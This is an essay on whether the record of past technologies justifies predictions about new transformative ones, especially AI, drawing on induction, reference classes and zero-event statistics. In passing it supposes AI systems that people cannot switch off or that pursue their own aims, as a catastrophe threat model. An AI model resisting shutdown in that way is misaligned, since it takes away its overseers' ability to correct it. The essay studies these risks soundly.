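# Does the record of past technologies justify predictions about new transformative ones?

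## The argument from past technologies, in its three forms

The argument from past technologies uses how earlier inventions turned out to predict how a new one will. People mostly use it to reassure. They argue that earlier generations feared the railway, electric light and the computer, yet life went on and by most measures improved, so the newest invention probably deserves less fear than it gets. Mistakes matter most with a transformative technology, one that changes most of economic and social life, as steam power and electricity did. A society may go without the benefits of such a technology for a generation if it wrongly fears it, or suffer damage that is hard to undo if it wrongly trusts it. The debate is now mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning is older and applies to any new technology.

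One recent version of the argument compares fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Rotondi reports on the History channel's website that the Ottoman sultan Murad IV allegedly walked through Istanbul in disguise and beheaded the coffee drinkers he caught. Sultans banned coffee houses on and off well into the eighteenth century to stop dissidents from meeting there. In London, Charles II proclaimed in December 1675 that coffee houses had "produced very evil and dangerous effects" and ordered them all to close in January. Human Progress, a website about long-run improvements in living standards, carries a podcast on this history from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new things. The implied conclusion is that AI will be fine too, since hardly anyone fears coffee now.

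In 2024, one critic looked for a valid argument in the comparison and largely failed to find one. A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. It might show a little more if someone had picked it at random from all past alarms. But people who bring up coffee chose it because it suited their argument, so it provides almost no evidence that a new alarm is false.

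Perhaps the coffee example instead reminds listeners of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and they decide that people generally worry too much. But they could as easily think of tobacco, leaded petrol or the painkiller OxyContin, where people worried too little until the harm was large. Anyone who uses the rule of thumb therefore has to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and the critic doubted that anyone had done this or perhaps ever could. Coffee is also not a clear case of a false alarm. Kings feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did. The critic gives coffee-house organising a part in both the French Revolution and the Glorious Revolution, in which Charles II's brother lost the throne thirteen years after the proclamation.

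The same critic worries about AI, and noticed that others who worry about it tell a similar story. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the prospect of releasing useful energy from atoms less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. Experts who call superintelligent machines impossible may also be wrong, but experts who called perpetual-motion machines impossible were right. The Rutherford story refutes complete certainty that something cannot happen, and the coffee story refutes complete certainty that every alarm is sound, but few people hold either view.

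### Outcomes, false alarms and mechanisms

All that disposes of the lone anecdote. It leaves standing some better arguments from history, and a person who cites coffee may have any of these in mind:

- *The argument from outcomes.* Past technologies ended acceptably. The new technology is relevantly like them. So it will probably end acceptably.
- *The argument from false alarms.* Past warnings about technologies were mistaken. The present warning is relevantly like them. So it is probably mistaken.
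- *The argument from mechanisms.* Certain causes made past technologies manageable. Those causes still operate and will act on the new technology. So it will probably be manageable.

The argument from outcomes is about how past technologies turned out, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone feared them. Schlott (2026) makes it in the headline of *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, by claiming that history reminds us that technology improves lives. To support the claim, someone would have to list past technologies by a rule fixed in advance and then look up how each one ended. The rule matters because people drop inventions that prove too dangerous and mostly remember the ones still in use, so a list made from memory tends to leave out failures such as hydrogen airships. The argument would be weaker if many of the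 listed technologies had done lasting harm, or if there were reason to think that the new technology lacks whatever made the old ones turn out well. Even the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who is about as enthusiastic about AI as anyone, concedes in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his firm a16z, that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes", often the same ones that did great good.

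Andreessen himself relies more on false alarms. He writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column for an Irish technology site, says much the same and gives an example from the 1940s, when newspapers called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might soon become "the monster in control". The evidence for this form of the argument is about the people who give warnings. A supporter needs a fair sample of past warnings, including those that came true, and has to separate out the warnings that people acted on. For example, programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, so the quiet New Year that followed is weak evidence that the worry was silly.

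Writers who stress the failed predictions disagree about how far back they go. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as predicted ends of civilisation that have not happened. Yet the essay finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution, and next to none after 1860, when trains and electric light were changing city life. If that is right, fears of the end of the world did not greet "every" important technology, and the record of false alarms is much shorter than Andreessen implies. Palladium also grants that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which should be assessed separately. This makes the record of failed warnings a starting point, and the details of a new case can reasonably change the estimate a great deal.

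Whether a technology turned out well is also a separate question from whether the warnings about it were false. A technology that nobody warned about may do great harm, and a warning may be wrong about a technology that causes harm in some other way.

The argument from mechanisms is more demanding, because whoever makes it has to explain *why* things went well. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote an example in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of doubters' arguments, most of which they reject. It comes from an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who says AI systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could kill everyone, and people will presumably learn from the lesser failures. For instance, once somebody noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, a great deal of research on fairness followed. Engineers went through something like this with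 engine fires. After vehicles burned, people found out why, and designers added firewalls and fire suppression, even though these made vehicles somewhat heavier and reduced their performance.

This argument can succeed without a long list of technologies, but it requires that failures start small, that somebody notices them, and that the repair arrives before a larger failure does. Evidence about any of these steps bears directly on the argument, which is an advantage over counting technologies that turned out well. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a system might fail, so prudence means preparing for the worst. That is reasonable advice, but it shows only that the steps are unproven for AI, not that they will fail. The view of AI as a "normal technology", whose effects arrive no faster than institutions can absorb them, rests mostly on an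 argument of this kind.

### Acceptable to whom

All three arguments depend on a word like "acceptable" or "manageable", which people may use to mean different things. Some mean that the human species survived. Some mean that benefits outweighed harms in the long run, counting later generations. Others mean that the people alive when the technology arrived were better off for it, which is often much harder to show. The power loom meets the first standard and, by most estimates, the second, but a handloom weaver who lost his living to it in the 1820s was worse off and got nothing from the cheap shirts of 1900.

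The effect of this choice is clear in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026), which compares the alarm over AI with a century of failed predictions about war. After the First World War, with its poison gas, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. European civilisation survived, and the nuclear war has not happened. But the next European war killed tens of millions of people, so the prime minister's warning, though false as a forecast about civilisation, was much closer to the truth for people alive in 1939 than reassurance would have been.

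Mueller describes the current alarm as a claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. Someone who believes that figure already thinks AI probably won't wipe out humanity in that time. An argument that ends in "it will probably be fine" therefore doesn't change their view. To change it, the record of past technologies would have to support a probability of extinction well below 10 percent. A long list of inventions that did more good than harm is not evidence about the risk of extinction.

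### Classes, thresholds and couplings

A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. A family that wants to know whether its new kitchen will be late can ask the neighbours. If eight of the last ten kitchens on the street were late, the base rate is eight in ten, which is probably a better guide than the builder's promise. But the family has to decide whom to ask. Customers of the same builder with houses of the same age make a closer comparison, but there may be only two of them. Technology is a very broad reference class that includes hair clips, glucose monitors and hydrogen bombs. Someone who classes AI as a technology in general will get a different base rate from someone who classes it as a weapon.

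A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves to a different state, often one that is hard to reverse. When somebody leans over the side of a canoe, the canoe tilts and comes back, and it does the same after slightly larger leans. At some angle it rolls over, and then sitting up straight again does not help. A paddler who reasons only from past leans would not expect this, because the canoe came back every time.

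In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. Motorway drivers who keep long gaps between them, for example, have time to brake when somebody ahead stops suddenly. If the same drivers in the same cars follow closely, that stop causes a pile-up within seconds. Coupling matters most to the argument from mechanisms, because learning from small failures takes time, and in a tightly coupled system a failure may not stay small for long enough.

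### Disagreement about history

Better information about a new technology may not settle which reference class to use. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), two Georgetown University scholars, read prominent writers on the future of AI and concluded that much of the writers' disagreement is about history and how technology changes over time, and much less about the machines. They call one camp "transformationalists", who expect AI with human-level abilities to remake society, and the other "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. Fisher and Severini leave aside whether this change would be good or bad.

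On their account, anyone with a view on the matter has to answer three questions, knowingly or not. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could people recognise it? Over what period does it make sense to predict technology at all? And will invention speed up, hold steady or stall? They say the answer to the third question depends on the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles to further progress. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each advance makes the next one easier and growth keeps accelerating. If bottlenecks dominate, progress slows, and if the two are balanced, it continues at roughly the present rate. No one can tell from past centuries which of these comes next, because people who agree about the past extrapolate from it differently.

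Their best illustration is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's research. Kurzweil sees in it a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, slows down and levels off, as it does when rabbits fill an island. Kurzweil has answered that they differ only over how long the levelling will take. The early stretch of an S-curve looks much like runaway growth, so the same record can fit both views. People who expect upheaval, like Kurzweil, argue from past technologies as freely as people who expect calm.

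Fisher and Severini read selected authors and did not measure how much of the disagreement would remain if everybody agreed about the technology. Their conclusion that history underlies the disagreement is therefore a judgement, though a well-argued one. They may also go too far in calling the answers to their questions beyond scientific proof, since one of their own examples is a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. He offered the figure only as a rough notion, but American use is now about 92 percent and still rising.

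## When past cases support a conclusion about a new one

Kurzweil and Modis drew opposite forecasts from much the same data. This can happen because everyone who argues from past technologies relies on induction, which is an inference from observed cases to one not yet observed. Even a very good induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

### Hume's bread and Russell's chicken

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked why people expect bread to nourish them. It always has, but that is a fact about loaves already eaten, and the next loaf may resemble them only in appearance. Hume argued that logic alone can't justify the expectation, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes and that something otherwise just like snow falls from the clouds and tastes of salt. Past experience can't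 justify it either, because concluding that the future will resemble the past from the fact that it always has so far assumes what needs to be proved.

Bertrand Russell gave the problem its best-known illustration in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him, but one day he wrings its neck. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, Russell distinguishes "past futures" from "future futures". People have seen many days that were once in the future, and those days resembled earlier ones, but nobody has seen a day that is still to come.

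Russell thought that the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will occur together again, though it never becomes certain. In his view, experience can neither prove nor disprove this principle, so people must either accept it as self-evident or give up every expectation about the future. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, a paper on this part of his book, argues that he did not show how anyone could know the principle. No answer to Hume's problem of induction has won general agreement.

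If Hume's problem defeats the optimist's inference from past technologies, it defeats the pessimist's as well, so critics of technological optimism can't use it to show that only the optimist is the chicken. A person who warns that complex systems tend to fail suddenly, or that companies cut corners when they race each other, has learned this from past systems and past companies. Without induction, we would have no reason to expect that someone who leaps from a roof will fall, or that a weapon that worked yesterday will work tomorrow. Hume himself wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and he wanted to know what that authority rests on.

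The chicken example does show, more narrowly, that a count of past cases can be sound evidence and still lose much of its weight when someone learns how the cases came about. The chicken knew that food came each morning but not why. Someone who knew what farmers keep chickens for would have expected the slaughter and taken each good meal as a sign that it was getting closer. Russell's example of the swans is similar. A man who has seen many white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are probably white. If he then learns that colour varies a great deal within many kinds of animal, he should be less confident, even though he has not seen a black swan and his earlier conclusion was reasonable.

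### The same cases fit rival rules

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even people who trust induction completely have to decide which regularity to project into the future. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before some future time T and green, or not examined before T and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second rule implies that emeralds first dug up after T will be blue.

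Goodman claimed that this problem is general, but he gave only examples. Becker (1977) supplied the missing argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*. Any data will "confirm" any prediction unless a theory of evidence includes a test of which generalisations are lawlike, meaning fit to be extended to new cases.

Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but some of the rival rules about technology are sensible. Suppose that every major technology so far has ended acceptably. That record fits the rule "technologies end acceptably". It fits equally well the rule "technologies end acceptably as long as people can switch them off", since people could switch off all the past ones. The first rule implies that a machine nobody can switch off will also end acceptably, while the second implies nothing about it. More examples of technologies that people could switch off would not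 help anyone choose between the two rules.

A pessimist could abuse this freedom to propose a narrower rule, because every new technology differs in some respect from everything before it. The telephone was the first machine to carry a voice between cities, but that was no reason to disregard all earlier experience. Anyone who proposes a narrower rule should give a reason to think the added condition affected how past cases ended. The condition that a machine has an off switch passes this test fairly easily, since people have often limited the damage from a faulty machine by turning it off.

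### Bismuth, wax and technology

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton (2003) gives a general account of where such reasons come from. He compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's". The inference about wax is poor, but the one about bismuth is so safe that chemistry textbooks print melting points after measurements on a few samples.

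Norton explains the difference by a fact of chemistry. Samples of an element generally have similar physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Some elements are exceptions, such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. Norton argues that "all induction is local", because every good induction depends on some fact of this kind, which he calls its *material postulate*, and such facts hold only within a limited domain.

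The practical benefit is that a doubter has something to investigate. It is hard to say how reliable "some, therefore all" is in general, because it works well in some cases and badly in others, but it is much easier to find out whether bismuth is an element. Before modern chemistry, people had failed both to turn lead into gold and to make organic matter from inorganic matter, and they could not tell which failure was permanent. Chemists later learned that lead and gold are different elements, which no chemical process can convert into each other, and that nothing in chemistry prevents making organic matter from inorganic matter.

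Norton has not fully answered Hume's problem of induction. If every induction needs a fact to support it, and people learn that fact by another induction, then the second induction needs its own supporting fact, and so on. In 2003 Norton replied that chains of reasons are ordinary in science and may end harmlessly in plain observations, though he admitted that how they end remains unclear. In a later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he grants that there is something like a regress here and that he owes an answer. This hardly matters for a dispute about technology, because both sides already accept many facts about engineering and human behaviour and can argue from those.

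"Technology" is a word more like "wax" than like "bismuth". It covers things that people make for a purpose, and nothing in that description implies that they end alike. For "technologies end acceptably" to carry over to a new one, more particular facts have to hold:

- Failures stay separate. When a steam boiler exploded, it killed people nearby and left other boilers running, so engineers could examine the wreck.
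- Harm shows itself while use is still limited. Asbestos fails here, because the cancers it causes take decades to appear, and builders had by then put it into a huge number of buildings.
- People can withdraw the thing. A government can ban a pesticide, but Australians have never managed to get rid of the cane toads they released in 1935 to eat beetles.
- Those who are able to withdraw it also want to, which is less likely when they take the profits and other people suffer the harm.

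These are claims about causes, so anyone who defends the argument from outcomes in this way ends up making the argument from mechanisms. An optimist can fairly object that people often rely on a regularity before anyone can explain it. Patients took aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Norton can agree, because on his account a fact can support an induction even if the person making it doesn't know the fact. Past technologies also differed greatly. If electricity, vaccines and aeroplanes all turned out acceptably, the reason may have less to do with the technologies than with something their societies shared, such as courts, newspapers, engineers and insurers. That would be a good reason to expect the next invention to turn out acceptably too.

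This argument is probably the best one for counting outcomes, but it depends on institutions such as courts and newspapers continuing to work, and a transformative technology may change them too. So it is more convincing for a new kind of battery than for something that would change how governments rule.

The same point has a form in probability. Let H be the hypothesis that technologies of the new kind end acceptably, and let E be the good record of past ones. The record raises the probability of H only if

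P(E | H) > P(E | not H),

that is, only if the good record was more likely on the supposition that H is true than on the supposition that it is false. Norton remarks that a white swan tells us nothing about whether all swans are white until someone judges how likely a white swan would be if they were not. Now imagine a critic who thinks that danger begins only when machines can prevent people from switching them off. This critic would expect the past record to look just as good if the new kind were deadly. The two probabilities are then equal, and the record cannot move the critic at all. An optimist has to argue instead that the critic's threshold is imaginary, or that a technology with such a threshold would have given some trouble already.

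### One technology in three classes

A base rate needs a reference class, and every new thing belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, that it affects the main theories of probability. Philosophers had previously treated it as a problem only for frequentism, which defines a probability as the share of cases in which something happens.

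In this example, the new technology is AI. It has uses across the whole economy, so it is a general-purpose technology, like steam power. It also belongs with weapons, because armies use it. Some people expect it to act on aims of its own, which would also place it with newly arrived competitors. A case counts as a catastrophe here if at least 1% of the people already living in the affected place died of it. The counts below are made up, only to show the arithmetic.

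| Reference class | Example | Cases | Catastrophes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Weapons | Gunpowder | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Competitors more capable than the residents | *Homo sapiens* in Neanderthal Europe | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Two people may accept every number in this table and still disagree. Anna is 80 percent confident that general-purpose technologies are the right guide to AI, 15 percent that weapons are, and 5 percent that competitors are. Her estimated probability of catastrophe is 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 12 percent. Ben gives the same classes 20, 30 and 50 percent, so his estimate is 1 + 9 + 35 = 45 percent. Anna thinks the comparison with competitors is far-fetched, yet it contributes 3.5 of her 12 percentage points, almost as much as the class she favours. Counting the sixty cases more carefully would do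 little to reduce their disagreement. It would help more to find out which features of the past cases led to the deaths, and whether AI has those features.

Each class can also be split. Ecologists have a rough rule that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. By that rule, the base rate of serious trouble from a newly arrived competitor is near 1 percent. If the class is instead other kinds of human that *Homo sapiens* met, it contains the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. Both disappeared, though researchers still dispute how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to this.

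Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, advised judging a case by the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works for car insurance, where a company can look up drivers of the same age in the same town. For AI, the class of general-purpose technologies that are also weapons and competitors has no past members, and any class large enough to give a percentage leaves out something that may matter.

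*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions, though they cannot solve it for an individual one. An insurer with a million customers can try different groupings and keep those that predict claims well. Nobody can do this with transformative technologies, which arrive a few times a century at most, so the choice of reference class has to rest on an argument.

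### The quarrel over the "outside view"

Many forecasters nevertheless hold that people rely too little on base rates. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the classic case in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), observing that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasts made from the *inside view*, using a project's plan and imagined scenarios, are usually too optimistic. Someone who takes the *outside view* instead "ignores the details of the case at hand" and looks up how similar projects went.

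Kahneman describes in McKinsey Quarterly how he learned this from experience. He and some colleagues were writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. One of them, Seymour Fox, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on those other teams a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. He claims more generally that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

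Large building projects provide better evidence. *The outside view*, a chapter of Jason Collins's course notes, describes the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's database of such projects. Planners typically overestimate the demand for a new railway by 51 percent, and officials have used figures like this to correct forecasts for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. The method suits railways because there are many of them, they resemble each other, and their promoters have similar reasons to exaggerate.

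The outside view isn't reassuring in itself. It corrected planners who were too hopeful, and it can also be applied to a company's plan to make a new technology safe by a certain date. If such plans go the way of other plans, the work will probably take longer than the company says. Kahneman and Lovallo's paper also finds that people are overly cautious about single risks because they forget that gains and losses even out over many gambles. An optimist might cite this finding, but it is good advice for a firm that places a hundred small bets, not for anyone facing a bet that would rule out further bets if lost.

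In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the evidence for using reference classes but objects to how loosely people use the term "outside view". He had noticed people, himself included, applying it to extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting by feel for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He complains that these methods get credit from research that supports the use of reference classes. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of the term still involve a reference class. He also quotes a claim that the outside view is the only way to study an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of machines with general human-level abilities) because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because the method works best when there are many past cases.

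Kokotajlo recommends replacing the terms "outside view" and "inside view" with the name of the actual method. A comparison with two or three loosely similar cases, for example, would be called an analogy, which implies less reliability. One reader found a real distinction behind the labels, which is that people use outside methods to find patterns and inside methods to find causes. A reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but nobody proposes dropping those words, and suggested that people instead stop and say what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal "very sensible" but stood by his own. The milder one seems sufficient. But Kokotajlo is right to complain about borrowed credibility, and his complaint applies to anyone who cites railway statistics to support a feeling that predictions of catastrophe sound absurd.

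Defenders of the outside view can still point out that detailed arguments about unfamiliar things have often gone wrong. One reason to expect this is that a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If a disaster requires five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Listeners tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though each added requirement makes it less probable. This is a fair warning to pessimists, but it applies just as much to the argument from mechanisms, which also needs several steps to go right. The probability is higher if several separate routes lead to the same outcome, since only one of them has to work.

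Some detailed arguments are still excellent. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from its expected path, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and found Neptune, all without needing a base rate for undiscovered planets. Norton uses the case to show how much a well-tested theory, here Newton's theory of gravitation, can strengthen an inference. Nobody has a comparably good theory of how societies respond to new technologies, so a detailed forecast of calm or ruin deserves much less trust than the astronomers' prediction did.

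The two views can also work together, as they did when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists compared its collisions with those of cosmic rays, which have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. The planets and stars are still there. This is an argument from past cases, and physics supplies the reason to think that the cases are alike in the respect that matters. The safety record of other expensive scientific instruments would have been a poor basis for the same conclusion, because a machine's price has nothing to do with whether its collisions are dangerous.

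## How much a run without catastrophe proves

Cosmic rays have struck planets and stars so many times that physicists could treat the absence of disaster as strong evidence of safety. Anyone who argues from past technologies has far fewer cases. Doctors have the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone, and they use some simple arithmetic from statistics to deal with it.

### Thirty technologies and no disaster

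Suppose a historian lists 30 major technologies, none of which ended civilisation. The observed rate of disaster is 0 in 30, but this does not show that the next technology carries no risk, just as 30 operations without a death do not show that a surgeon's next patient cannot die.

Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this problem in the eighteenth century, when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated every possible rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely at first, then updated the odds using the observations. Under his *rule of succession*, if s of n trials ended in disaster, the probability of disaster on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 0 disasters in 30 trials, that is 1/32, or about 3 percent. This is the same as adding one disaster and one safe technology to the historian's list and then calculating the share of disasters.

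Statisticians call such a starting assumption a *prior*. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent than to rates in between. Using it is like adding half a disaster and half a safe technology to the record, so the estimate is 0.5/31, or about 1.6 percent, which is about half of Laplace's figure for the same 30 technologies.

The *rule of three* estimates how high the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each technology has a probability p of ending civilisation, the chance that all 30 are safe is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 9.5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p is approximately 3/n for n technologies, which here gives 3/30, or 10 percent. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that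 have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. For shorter records, Richard Browne, a statistician at a Texas hospital, suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which is nearly exact.

Ten percent is therefore an upper limit, whereas 3 percent and 1.6 percent are estimates. Some people use the upper limit as an estimate to be careful, but this can overstate the risk. Suppose a hospital offers two operations and has done each 30 times without a death. Adding the limits gives a 20 percent risk of death for a patient who has both, which would be right only if both true risks were surprisingly high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the overstatement grows as such limits are combined.

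This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability stays the same, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a business statistics textbook, notes for the rule of three. Technologies satisfy neither condition very well. Railways, steamships and mechanised mills all used steam engines, so perhaps they are closer to one trial than to three. The risk has probably not stayed constant either, since the spinning wheel, for example, could not have ended civilisation. Any count of this kind is further complicated because nobody would be here to compile the list if one of the 30 technologies had ended civilisation.

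The historian also has to decide what counts as one technology. The list might have only 10 entries if it is limited to the broadest kinds, such as steam and electricity, but could easily reach 300 if it includes narrower ones such as the telephone and the refrigerator.

| Safe technologies counted | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper limit (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
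| 300 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The past is the same in all three rows. A person who wants a reassuring number can get one by counting refrigerators separately.

Laplace's prior is also strange for this purpose. Before any technology has appeared, it gives the first a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation, and I doubt anyone believes that about an early technology such as pottery. Suppose someone instead starts at 1 percent, and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen one disaster in 100 technologies. After 30 safe ones, their estimate is 1/130, or about 0.8 percent. The same record that lowers Laplace's estimate from 50 percent to 3 barely changes theirs. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend stating what one already knows and building it into the prior, because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice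 when nothing has happened yet. "It is better to be candid than conservative", they write. Much of the dispute about technology is therefore about the starting estimate, which does not come from the count.

### Eighty-one years of nuclear weapons

People often cite nuclear weapons as the hardest case that humanity has managed so far. They have existed for 81 years, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war with each other. If the risk of such a war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 0.999⁸¹, or about 92 percent.

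The run is therefore only about twice as likely if the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 percent as it is if the risk is 1 percent. Someone who thought the two figures equally plausible in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 68 percent and the higher one about 32 percent. The difference between them matters a great deal, because over the next hundred years a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear war, and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent to about 10 percent. The run would have to last about 330 years from 1945 to be twenty times as likely on the lower figure as on the higher one.

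The run does provide strong evidence against much higher risks. At 5 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without catastrophe is under 2 percent, so anyone who believed that figure in 1945 should have abandoned it by now. Strictly, the count should begin in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became the second nuclear state, but dropping four years hardly changes the result. If the risk varied from year to year, the calculation works roughly as well for its average, though an average cannot show whether the risk is rising or falling today.

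Experts disagree about how likely nuclear war has been, and the run without one cannot fully settle the question. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two, and that one estimate based on near misses puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding war at less than even. Other scholars, including Mueller, think the probability of war was always very low. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* credits nuclear weapons with deterring great-power war since 1945, and uses their history to argue that people should accept the dangers of advanced AI for its benefits. But the essay also acknowledges that nuclear war remains possible as long as the weapons exist, and that the peace has lasted long enough for many people to forget this. These claims are compatible,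 because deterrence may have prevented several wars and still fail about once a century.

### When the old conditions may not hold

So far the arithmetic assumes that the next case follows the same rules as the earlier ones, which is often what people disagree about. A simple formula allows for the doubt:

risk = w × r + (1 − w) × q

Here w is the probability that the old conditions still hold, r is the risk estimated from the record, and q is the risk if the conditions have changed. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident that a new technology is like the old ones (w = 0.7), takes r = 1/32 from Laplace's rule, and puts the risk at 20 percent if the technology is different (q = 0.2). The total risk is 0.7 × 1/32 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 8 percent. These inputs are illustrative.

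Nearly three quarters of that 8 percent comes from the second term, so a longer record would not help much. If the historian had 300 safe technologies instead of 30, r would fall to about 0.3 percent, but the total only to about 6 percent. Finding out whether the new technology is different would help far more, because raising w to 0.95 brings the total down to 4 percent.

q cannot be estimated from the record, because it describes what happens when the record no longer applies. The estimate has to come from an argument about the technology itself or from cases in another reference class. q need not be high, since new conditions can be safer than old ones. If q were 1 percent, the total would be about 2.5 percent, which is less than r.

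History offers some evidence about w. People have often said that the latest technology was unlike anything before it. If they were usually wrong about the differences that mattered, an optimist has a reason to set w high. That reason is weaker when someone can name a specific difference that matters, such as the lack of an off switch.

### The long peace

Counting disasters also ignores how bad each one was. This matters a lot when harm has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a United States where the average height is still 1.7 metres but heights follow a power law, which is a heavy-tailed pattern. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured them in random order would find one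 tiny person after another and, until they reached a giant, would become quite sure of an average that was far too low.

A similar mistake is possible with technologies. Suppose that 99 in every 100 do one unit of harm and the other does 1,000 units. The true average is then about 11 units. But a list of 30 technologies has a 74 percent chance of including none that do 1,000 units. The historian would then calculate an average of 1 unit and see no variation to suggest that anything was missing. Nobody has shown that harm from technologies follows such a pattern. Battle deaths in wars apparently do, and researchers have argued for years about what a long quiet period in that record means.

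Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Among the deadlier wars, the probability of a war with x deaths is roughly proportional to x^−1.53. Raising the death threshold tenfold therefore makes wars above it only about 3.4 times as rare. The Second World War, with more than 16 million recorded battle deaths, fits the same curve as wars that killed ten thousand. The start dates look as if wars began at random, at a constant average rate of about one every two years.

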